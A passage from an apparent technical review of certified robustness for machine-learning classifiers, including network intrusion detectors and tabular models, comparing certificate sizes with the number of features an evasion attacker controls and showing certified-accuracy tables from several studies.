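Two language models achieved certified accuracy of 69 and 55 per cent against changes of that size on CIC-IDS-2018, and 65 and 100 per cent on HIKARI-2021. On RT-IoT2022, neither reached 4 per cent with the standard training. The models had to be trained on noisy records because noise otherwise disrupted their labels. On CIC-IDS-2018, this training raised one model's certified accuracy for a distance of 0.05 from 20.6 to 76 per cent. The labels it chose by voting were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent before the defence.

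This certificate allows all the controllable features to change at once, but each only slightly. A TCP flag is either 0 or 1, so switching one moves the record by a distance of 1. The median certificate on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.46 for the better model, and it rose only to 0.96 with four times as much noise. Both values are below 1, so the median certificate does not cover a sender who switches a single flag, even though the study counts flags as controllable.

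The certificate also assumes that indirectly controllable features stay the same. A sender who adds packets changes the rates and averages that the monitor computes for the whole connection, so the proof does not cover the resulting record. The mean and spread of packet delays are linked, so the certificate covers some combinations of them that no sender could produce, but it remains valid.

### Attackers who control dozens of features

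The median certificates for tabular data covered three and four changed features, while Li's attacker controls 14 to 27 features and Zaro's controls 42. A certificate for four changes does not guarantee that these attackers would fail, because they can change a fifth feature. They may still fail, because the certificate also has to hold for changes to features they may not control.

Larger certificates are possible, but they reduce accuracy. The next table gives certified accuracy on Weather, in per cent, when Hammoudeh and Lowd divided its 128 features among different numbers of models. The last row is for a predictor that always gives the median temperature from the training data.

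| Models | No changes | 2 changes | 4 changes | 6 changes | 8 changes | 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.3 | 62.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 76.1 | 64.7 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 0.9 |
| 45 | 58.0 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 38.8 | 31.3 | 22.9 |
| Constant prediction | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

An attacker cannot fool a predictor that always gives the same answer, so a defence is useful only if it does better than this constant predictor. With ten changed features, the version with 45 models does better by just one percentage point. On Ames, the best version tested with ten changed features only matched the constant predictor, at 31.4 per cent.

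The limit that Bhagoji and colleagues proved also applies to certificates. If a malicious record and a harmless one differ in six features, no classifier can label both correctly and certify both for three changes, because three changes to each could make them identical. With 82 features, 41 changes to each can make any two records identical, so no classifier could certify both a malicious and a harmless record against changes to any 42 features, the number Zaro's attacker controls.

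A defender mainly needs certificates for malicious inputs, and can make them larger by requiring fewer votes to raise an alarm. If 8 of the 25 models are enough, a file with 18 malicious votes stays flagged after ten changes instead of five. But the detector will raise more false alarms, and an attacker needs only a few changes to make it flag a harmless file.

### When one action changes several features

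A certificate's limit applies to every feature that ends up different, whether or not the attacker meant to change it. As the credit and fraud cases showed, changing one field often changes others. A sender who pads their packets changes the total number of bytes, the mean packet size and the bytes per second. If those features belong to three different groups, one action can alter three votes. Two such actions could alter six votes and overturn the 18-to-7 result, which is certified for only five changed features.

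The defender can reduce this problem by putting linked features in the same group, so that one action alters only one vote. This also lets the model use the relations between those features. But a connection's features may be so closely linked that only a few groups remain, and a vote among five models can certify at most two changes.
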